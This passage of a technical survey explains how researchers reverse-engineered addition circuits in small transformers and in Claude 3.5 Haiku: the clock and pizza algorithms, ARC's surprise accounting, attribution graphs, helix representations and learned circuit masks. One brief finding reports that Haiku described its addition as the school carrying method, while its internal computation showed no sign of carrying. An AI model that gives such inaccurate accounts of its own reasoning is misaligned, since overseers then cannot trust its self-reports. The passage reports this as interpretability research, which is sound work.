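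| c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With only the frequency k = 1, 2 scores highest, but only by 0.38. The next-highest answers, 1 and 3, score poorly at k = 2, so adding that frequency widens the lead to 1.60. Additional frequencies matter much more modulo 113, where the next-highest answers at any single frequency score 0.998.

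### Which part does which step

Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The researchers matched the steps to the parts of the transformer as follows.

| Part | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Turns a and b into sines and cosines | Only six frequencies have a noticeable size in the matrix, and later parts use five of them |
| Attention | Brings a and b together at the equals sign and starts to multiply them | Two of the four heads approximate products of sines and cosines at one frequency; the other two enlarge the embeddings |
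| MLP | Produces cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) | For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains over 85 per cent of the variance |
| Output | Compares the sum with each c and adds up the frequencies | Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, reproduce the output weights with an error under 0.55 per cent |

Measurements of the MLP's activity agree with the weights. Along the ten directions that the output weights read, the sines and cosines of w(a + b) that the algorithm requires explain 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. A sum of five cosines with fitted sizes explains 95 per cent of the variance in the whole network's logits, of which there are about 1.4 million, one for each combination of a, b and c.

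The ablations give stronger support. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

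Unlike the name circuit, this one performs better than the full network, and every frequency matters. The steps within a frequency run in series, and the five frequencies are copies of the same circuit running in parallel. The copies are not backups for one another, because each helps separate the correct answer from wrong answers that the others score almost as highly.

Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers follow it through training. They measured how well the network did on its training pairs with the five frequencies removed, and found that it came to depend on them between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. The circuit explains the network's sharp improvement on new pairs, but that improvement came only after the circuit had formed, while weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights, was removing what the network had memorised.

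### The clock and the pizza

The trigonometric identities multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. An attention head can do this multiplication, because it multiplies values by attention weights and both depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained some networks to add modulo 59 with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which only adds the two embeddings and so can't do the multiplication. Both kinds learned the task. Zhong and colleagues called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock, and found that the network with constant attention used a different one, which they called the pizza.

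The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but uses the midpoint between the two numbers:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The area closest to that line forms two opposite slices, so the network can find the answer by working out which slices contain the midpoint. The midpoint gives only half the angle of the sum, so the network must double it. Absolute values can do this approximately without multiplying a by b, since |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Two ReLU units can compute each absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

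The two algorithms produce different logits at each frequency:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In the modulo 7 example, 3 and 6 are almost opposite at k = 1, where the factor is 0.22, so the correct answer's lead falls from 0.38 to 0.08. At k = 2 the same two numbers are close together and the factor is 0.90. Adding the two pizzas gives a lead of 0.76.

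Parallel copies therefore help the pizza algorithm more than the clock algorithm, because they also compensate for the values of a − b at which a single pizza copy fails. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in the embeddings. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent of its answers right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right, while the network with ordinary attention got 100 per cent. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

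The researchers then varied the attention continuously between constant and ordinary. Networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched only at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. Some networks fell between the two algorithms. A single network may run both, with clocks on some of its circles and pizzas on others.

Many networks did neither. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones had circular embeddings. In some of the rest, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work. Their count makes it hard to treat the circle as inevitable. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, which may be true of the networks researchers usually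 analyse.

### How unreliable neurons give a reliable answer

Nanda and colleagues showed what the MLP outputs, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) argues that they did not explain how its ReLU neurons compute that output. Zhong and colleagues described the MLP's behaviour by running it on every input. This becomes impossible for larger problems, and the resulting description is no shorter than a full list of the MLP's inputs and outputs.

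*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) fills much of this gap for a simpler network without attention, which adds modulo 23 with 512 ReLU neurons. Each neuron's input and output weights follow cosine waves at the same single frequency. The input wave is shifted by an angle φ, called its phase, and the output wave has a phase of 2φ. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases are spread almost evenly around the circle.

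To see why these patterns matter, it helps to replace the ReLU with squaring, as He and colleagues do in their theory. A neuron receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

Squaring this and multiplying by the outgoing weight for c, which is cos(wc + 2φ), gives

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The algorithm depends on the first term in the brackets, which is the same for every neuron. The other two terms are errors that depend on φ and cancel when we add up neurons with evenly spread phases. The sum therefore indicates the answer well, even though a single neuron's output does not. He et al. compare this to a majority vote.

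*Modular addition without black-boxes* describes the MLP as computing a numerical integral. The calculation above shows one way to understand this, since a sum over many evenly spaced phases approximates an integral over φ. If we do that integral with a ReLU instead of a square, the factor in front becomes a multiple of |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the same factor as in the pizza formula.

When the network uses every frequency, the squared version has a main peak at a + b and two peaks half as high above the baseline at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the correct answer, 2, scores 1.25, while 6 and 5 score 0.38 and everything else scores the baseline of −0.5. The correct answer still scores highest, but He and colleagues call what the network computes a flawed indicator function, because an indicator function is 1 at the right answer and 0 everywhere else.

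They also explain how each neuron acquires its frequency. A neuron's random starting weights contain all the frequencies. During training, the one that starts out largest, with its incoming and outgoing phases best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate. The dominant frequency differs between neurons, so the network ends up with several copies of the algorithm at different frequencies.

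### Two algorithms or one?

Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms depends partly on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both are versions of one template, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. Similarly, a programmer can write the same search procedure with different data structures.

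The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a sum modulo 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 4 when divided by 5. The numbers with the first remainder are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and those with the second are 4, 9 and 14, so the sum must be 14. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers equally spaced round the circle. The method needs a modulus with suitable factors, so it does not work for 113, which is prime.

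McCracken and colleagues replace exact cosets with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together at a given frequency. At k = 1 modulo 7, the neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3. At k = 2, the numbers go round the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so the neighbours of 2 are 5 and 6. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {5, 2, 6} have only 2 in common. Each set contains the answers with positive scores at its frequency in the table above. The network adds graded scores instead of comparing sets, but each frequency narrows down the answer in a similar way.

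This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If each of m randomly chosen frequencies contributes a perfect cosine, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer leads every rival by more than a fraction δ of its own score, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a lead of a tenth and a probability of 90 per cent, six frequencies are enough, which is close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. A modulus ten times larger needs only eight. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this slow, logarithmic growth in trained networks, including clocks and pizzas. Modulo 66, where exact cosets exist, the networks also preferred frequencies that produce them.

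The template covers many networks because it leaves out how each one computes its waves. One-layer networks without trainable embeddings learn all of the roughly n/2 frequencies, but adding a trainable embedding or a second layer reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the number drops or how many neurons each frequency needs.

A second paper by several of the same researchers makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that clock and pizza networks compute nearly the same thing even in detail. In both, a first-layer neuron usually has the same phase for a as for b, so its input is

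(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

Whatever its phase, the neuron receives information about a and b only through the sum of their two points on the circle, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. The researchers examined groups of neurons with the same frequency in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints do, whereas a clock would have produced a circle. After measuring phases in hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

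If they are right, Nanda and colleagues' account needs revision only in the middle, where attention was supposed to do much of the multiplying. The circular embeddings and the cosines in the output remain. But Zhong and colleagues' networks still behave differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean that the correct answer's logit depends heavily on a − b, the pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. The shared disc shows that both networks start from the same kind of information, but it does not by itself explain why their outputs differ so much. The argument also covers only networks with circular embeddings.

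### How much must an explanation explain?

After several years of work on this simple task, researchers still disagree about one of its steps. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed what should count as finishing such work. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They tried seriously to understand one with 432 but did not succeed.

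For ARC, explaining a network means estimating how well it performs by reasoning from its weights instead of running it on examples. One test compares the estimate's error with the error from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. A stricter test, surprise accounting, adds up two kinds of surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The first kind comes from facts about the weights that the explanation has to check, and the second is whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy given the explanation. Full understanding requires the total to be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. An explanation that lists case after case fails this test because it uses too many bits.

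The networks ARC has studied most must find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each. The smallest has two neurons, ten parameters and two inputs, x₀ and x₁. In an ideal version that the researchers built by hand, one neuron ends at ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other at ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Whichever neuron is active shows which input is smaller. The trained network approximates this and is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs.

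*AlgZoo*'s account of the network takes about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size, takes 14. The network is linear within each of several regions of possible inputs. In four of these regions, the researchers checked which input has the larger coefficient, which takes one bit per region. In two others, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, which takes 11 bits per region. From these facts the researchers could calculate the error rate almost exactly, so hardly any surprise remained. They think training plausibly put in 40 bits.

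Checking region by region does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the computation. For the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers and is 98.5 per cent accurate, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. They are less sure that this analysis counts as full understanding.

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers with 16 neurons and is 95.3 per cent accurate. One neuron holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest exceeds it, as in the running maximum. Three more neurons help to track the largest number with one position left out. This is useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. Using this idea, the researchers hand-built a network that is 99 per cent accurate.

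The hand-built network needs 22 neurons, though, and most of the trained network's 16 neurons do not correspond to any of them. As with the artificial curve detectors, the hand-built version shows only that its algorithm is sufficient. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that the researchers could not simplify, and small errors in the description of each neuron add up, so the researchers could not derive the 95.3 per cent from the weights.

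Nanda and colleagues' network has about 226,000 parameters, about 500 times as many, but we can describe it far better. Its weights repeat a few waves, so a short formula covers most of them. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The current account would still probably not meet ARC's standard, because Nanda and colleagues measured their formula's accuracy by testing it on the possible pairs, and the later proofs assume that neurons follow perfect waves. Hilton mentions their work as an earlier attempt at full understanding, but does not think the field is close to achieving it for the networks in AlgZoo.

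It is not obvious that algorithmic interpretation should adopt this standard. ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use to predict a network's behaviour, and its *Competing with sampling* accepts that they may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm could use an explanation of this kind, with no reference to a circle, to predict an addition network's error rate. The five-cosine formula leaves 5 per cent of the variance in the logits unexplained, but it shows readers how the network adds.

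## Two-digit addition in large language models

Large language models also learn to add, although their training text covers many other tasks. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to addition and other behaviours. The researchers used learned features as nodes because they considered single neurons too polysemantic.

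### Features in place of MLP neurons

The features of a sparse autoencoder show what a network represents at one point, but not how an MLP computed it. A transcoder imitates the MLP by predicting its output from its input, using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

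a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ), and ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k.

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ is the list of feature activations, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises prediction errors and feature activity, and the penalty on activity keeps most features off.

Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

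To study one prompt, the researchers build a closer copy of the original model, called the local replacement model. They add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed terms, and freeze the attention patterns and the layer normalisation scaling at their original values. The copy's output then matches the original's exactly, but only because the error terms supply whatever the features do not capture.

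An attribution graph describes this copy. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the weight between them on this prompt. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3, and the input to t is the sum of such contributions. The full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while explaining about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

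### What an attribution graph leaves out

The graph's largest omission is why attention heads attend where they do. It includes the heads' OV circuits, which determine what they copy, but leaves out the QK circuits that determine where they attend. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but omits the important step, the match between the two "Aunts". For 36+59, it likewise doesn't show why heads copy information about the two numbers to the equals sign.

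The error terms have no inputs, so tracing stops wherever one of them matters. The graph also omits features that another part of the model has switched off, even if the answer depends on their being off. The transcoder may also compute the right output differently from the MLPs. When the researchers disturbed the same features in the local copy and the original, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew in later layers. They therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model.

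### Two routes to 95

The researchers could check each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graph for 36+59 contains a pathway for the size of the sum and another for its last digit.

| | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| What operations does it perform? | It combines "near 36" with "near 60" to get "the sum is near 92" | It combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "the sum ends in 5" |
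| What role do they play? | They favour answers of about the right size | They favour answers with the right last digit |
| What algorithm do they form? | Approximate addition, using stored combinations of rough sizes | A lookup in a memorised table of one-digit sums |

The steps within each pathway run in series, and the pathways run in parallel until later features combine their results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the estimate can be wrong by 3 without affecting the answer. The model also doesn't need to carry a 1, because the estimate already includes the contribution of the last digits. The table omits a further path that estimates the size with intermediate precision.

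The middle step in each pathway is a "lookup table" feature, which responds to a particular combination of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs such a step. Before its threshold, a feature adds one amount that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. If f is this total, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for both pairs on the left. But then at least one pair on the right must also activate it, although those pairs add up to 4 and 6. So no feature can detect a sum in general directly from the two numbers. Lookup features solve this by detecting separate combinations, which later features can group by sum.

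### Suppressing a digit

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features in Haiku by reversing their sign, keeping the attention patterns fixed. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the last-digit pathway but left the size pathway mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, as expected if the model added 9 to itself and kept the original tens digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. Suppressing the features for the rough sizes of the two numbers weakened the size pathway but not the last-digit pathway.

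These results are good evidence that the pathways are separable, but only partly support the detailed account of the digits. The changes in the answer are the most useful evidence. Some changes in other features match the graph automatically, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had found the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same kinds of features as before, with no sign of carrying. The model does add 6 and 9, but the rest of its reply describes the method taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

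### A bag of heuristics

Haiku's pathways resemble what Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, using the models' own neurons as nodes. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules that each make the right answer a little more likely.

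Activation patching first revealed a circuit in which a few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs compute the answer. In Llama 3 8B, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. Each operation needed only about 200 neurons, or roughly 1.5 per cent, in each of the 16 middle and late layers. For example, one neuron important for "226 − 68 =" responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range.

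The researchers defined types of rule, such as "the first number is even", and matched neurons to them automatically. A neuron matched a rule if the prompts that activated it most had an overlap of more than 0.6 with the prompts the rule predicted. This method classified 91 per cent of the important neurons.

The strongest evidence comes from using the rules to choose which neurons to ablate. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. Removing neurons from several rules that apply to the same prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that do not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even at early stages of training.

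The rules also help explain Llama's mistakes. Prompts that it answered wrongly matched more rules on average than those it answered correctly, so the mistakes did not come from matching too few rules. However, the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the prompts it got wrong.

This account does not explain how the neurons get their information. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 depends on some calculation of the result, and a list of rules without their connections leaves that calculation out.

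### A helix and a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied three models on the same 10,000 sums that Anthropic used. GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

In all three, the residual stream at a number a approximately follows a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of different periods:

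h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

The matrix C places these nine values in the residual stream. The position on the circle with T = 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it represents the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles at T = 10 are 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to 540, which is equivalent to 180, the angle for 5. At T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 is the angle for 95.

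In principle the T = 100 circle gives the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the T = 10 circle. If the angles are noisy, the T = 100 circle gives the answer's approximate size and the T = 10 circle gives its last digit, much like Haiku's two pathways. The straight line can distinguish 95 from 195, which have the same angles on every circle.

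The researchers tested the helix by patching their helical fit of a number's representation into GPT-J's run on a different sum. Patching the real representation raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the helix, 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions, and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. At the equals sign, a helix for the sum sometimes fitted better than a statistical summary with three times as many dimensions.

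In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that helix into an answer. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough to complete 80 per cent of the prompts. Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted lines and waves preserved about three-quarters of their performance.

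The proposed algorithm is less certain than the representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and only hypothesise that it uses trigonometric identities. Finding a helix for the sum does not show that the model uses the proposed algorithm, because if the model represents numbers as helices, any method of adding could produce one. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models. For some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix worked less well than the statistical summary.

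### How far the accounts conflict

Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models cannot explain their disagreement. Their different levels of detail explain more of it. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave in a + b with a period of 10, and the neuron is active only near the peak. Nikankin and colleagues could correctly classify it as a rule about the last digit of the sum, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would also be correct to describe it as reading the helix.

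They do conflict over whether these neurons belong to a single general method. Ameisen and colleagues take a middle position and call Haiku's circuit a "graph of heuristics" because simple rules feed more precise ones. At least for Haiku, their lookup features supply an intermediate step missing from the other two accounts. Some of Haiku's features, such as those for numbers that start with 9, do not fit the wave description. The evidence for Haiku therefore favours connected rules over a pure clock, but it does not show what happens in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J.

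Later work supports parts of both views. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B calculates with hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, the model first adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to 2, for February, rather than adding on a 12-month circle. The study isolated 28 neurons that write to the waves used in the sum. This is evidence that the model reuses a general addition mechanism, although the study covers only one model.

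*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a circuit of this kind justifies some trust in the model's answers to unseen sums, as long as the model keeps using it. However, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports experiments in which better periodic representations of numbers did not prevent accuracy from collapsing on longer ones. This weakens the inference from periodic representations to a general rule for addition. But longer numbers also test whether a model can represent its inputs, so the failure may not lie entirely in the addition.

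### From one graph to every sum

The edges of a graph for 36+59 depend on feature activations, attention patterns and error terms from that one prompt. Another sum may use different features, so the graph alone does not give an algorithm for addition. To generalise, a researcher needs to know when each feature is active across all the sums and which connections stay the same.

Testing all 10,000 sums shows which ones activate a feature. It also exposed mistakes in the researchers' labels. For example, based on ordinary text, they had labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represents "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Both labels predict that the feature is active on 36+59, but only the first predicts that it is active on 37+58. For most behaviours, researchers can't correct such errors this way because they have no complete set of inputs to test.

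For the connections, the researchers used virtual weights, which do not depend on the prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* had already shown that transcoder circuits separate into terms that depend on the input and terms that do not. In a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight from s to t is

V_st = (Σ_ℓ W_dec^{s→ℓ}) · W_enc^t,

where the sum covers the layers between the two features. Many large virtual weights are interference weights, like those that Turner and colleagues described. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, most connections made sense. Features for "say a number ending in 5", for instance, received input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

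The result is close to a general algorithm, but virtual weights cover only direct paths through the residual stream and omit the attention that brings the numbers together. They also belong to the replacement model rather than to Haiku itself. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to test whether their simplified graphs could produce the answers alone, because the graphs omit routine but necessary parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. The account of Haiku therefore has no equivalent of Nikankin and colleagues' faithfulness score.

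Prompts that aren't explicitly arithmetic provide better evidence of generality. The "6 + 9" feature is also active in academic citations, where Haiku predicts a volume's year from its number and the year the journal began. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as the lookup account implies. In this case, the addition circuit is part of a larger circuit that recognises the journal. It remains unknown what triggers the addition and how the model selects the numbers to add.

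### Anthropic's change of priorities

Addition is an unusually favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples covered a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic later made the method available for other models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and researchers from five organisations published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features.

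In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that full mechanistic understanding was no longer its main focus. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. It changed focus partly because newer models do more reasoning that does not appear in their written output, and because investigators need to find out why models have behaved badly in real incidents.

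The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. It uses tools that do this in monitoring, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A description of what a model is representing can help an investigator without explaining how the model computed it, so much of this work is closer to semantic than to algorithmic interpretation. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

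## Joining circuits for string edits and speech sounds

In the cases so far, the network combines its own circuits and researchers try to work out how. Researchers can also combine circuits themselves. They find a circuit for each of several simple tasks, take the union of the masks, and check whether the result can do something new. Success may suggest, but doesn't prove, that the network itself uses these circuits as subroutines. A subroutine is a piece of a program that the programmer writes once and the program runs whenever it needs that operation. A network with subroutines should therefore keep different operations in separate parts and reuse the same part whenever it needs the same operation.

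### A network that learned addition twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested for both properties with learned masks. They trained a network, froze its weights, then trained a mask over them for one part of the task, with a penalty for each weight the mask kept.

One network either added or multiplied two numbers modulo 100, depending on an extra input that specified the operation. The masks for the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the hidden layers, which suggests some specialisation. When the researchers ran a feedforward network with only its addition weights and set the extra input to multiplication, it tended to add.

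In another experiment, the network had to compute both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The researchers gave the feedforward network one pair at a time, so it could have used the same weights for both sums, but it learned addition separately for each. The mask for a + b scored 100 per cent on that sum and 1 per cent on c + d, which is chance. Removing the masked weights from the full network lowered accuracy on a + b to 20 per cent but left c + d at 94 per cent.

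Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard because of routing. To use one adder for both sums, the network would have to bring c and d into the same internal format as a and b, and ordinary weights transform data whenever they move it. Attention partly separates moving data from transforming it, which may be one reason GPT-2 can reuse heads for names and colours. But the researchers also found little sign of reuse in a transformer that translated commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They trained it on every kind of command, then learned a mask to select the weights needed for only some of them. If the network had learned a general rule for "twice", the same weights should have worked for the remaining commands, but accuracy on those commands fell sharply with the mask applied.

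### Masks that work on untrained networks

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) looked for subnetworks that carry out intermediate operations, which the command experiment did not do for "twice". In one task, a network picks the odd one out of four pictures. Three of the pictures show one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth breaks one of these two conditions. The researchers learned a mask that selects a subnetwork for "inside". If the network checks the two conditions separately, this subnetwork should be better at spotting pictures that break "inside" than pictures that break "contact". With the subnetwork removed, the rest of the network should be better at spotting pictures that break "contact".

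Many results followed this pattern, both in image networks and in a small language model that did a similar task with grammar, but the separation was often incomplete. In some networks trained on contact and the number of shapes, the contact check seemed to occupy a small subnetwork while the number check was more spread out.

Lepori and colleagues then repeated the procedure on untrained networks with random weights. Mask training still found subnetworks that computed one condition and not the other. Choosing which random weights to keep is itself a form of learning, so a mask can create a function that the network never had. Ablation distinguished the trained networks from the random ones. Removing the subnetwork from a random image network reduced accuracy to chance on both conditions, instead of lowering it on only one. However, three of the six results for one trained image network,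 ResNet50, did not differ significantly from those for random networks. A mask that performs a task is therefore weak evidence about the network it came from, unless removing the same parts from the full network has the expected effect.

### Learning a mask for each string edit

Mondorf and colleagues went further and joined the masks. Their network performs ten edits on strings of symbols, and six of these edits take a single string as input.

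| Edit | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The other four take two strings. Append joins them in the given order, prepend joins them in the opposite order, and the last two remove the first and second string, respectively.

The network is an encoder-decoder transformer with about 58 million parameters. Six encoder layers process the instruction and the string, and six decoder layers generate the answer one token at a time. Cross-attention heads in the decoder bring in information from the encoder. The researchers trained the network on about 83,000 examples, including some that apply several edits in a row. It reached at least 94 per cent accuracy on each single-string edit and between 83 and almost 100 per cent on the others.

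The nodes are the individual numbers that the attention and MLP modules output. With N nodes there are 2^N possible masks, far too many to try, and gradient-based training cannot adjust a value that jumps from zero to one. Continuous sparsification, which Lepori and colleagues also used, replaces the jump with a slope that gradually steepens. Each node i gets an adjustable number s_i, and training minimises

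L = L_CE(M, M_s) + λ Σ_i σ(βs_i),

where M is the full network, σ is the sigmoid function, and M_s is the network with each node set to

σ(βs_i) · z_i + (1 − σ(βs_i)) · z̃_i.

As before, z_i is the node's normal value and z̃_i its ablation value. The first term of the loss, the cross-entropy, is small when the circuit gives high probability to the outputs that the full network favours. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises larger circuits.

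The number β rises during training. If s_i is 0.05, the soft mask σ(βs_i) is 0.51 when β is 1, so the node takes roughly the midpoint between its normal and ablation values. When β reaches 200, the soft mask is 0.99995. If s_i is −0.05, it is 0.00005 at that point. The final mask keeps every node with a positive s_i, and the network's weights never change.

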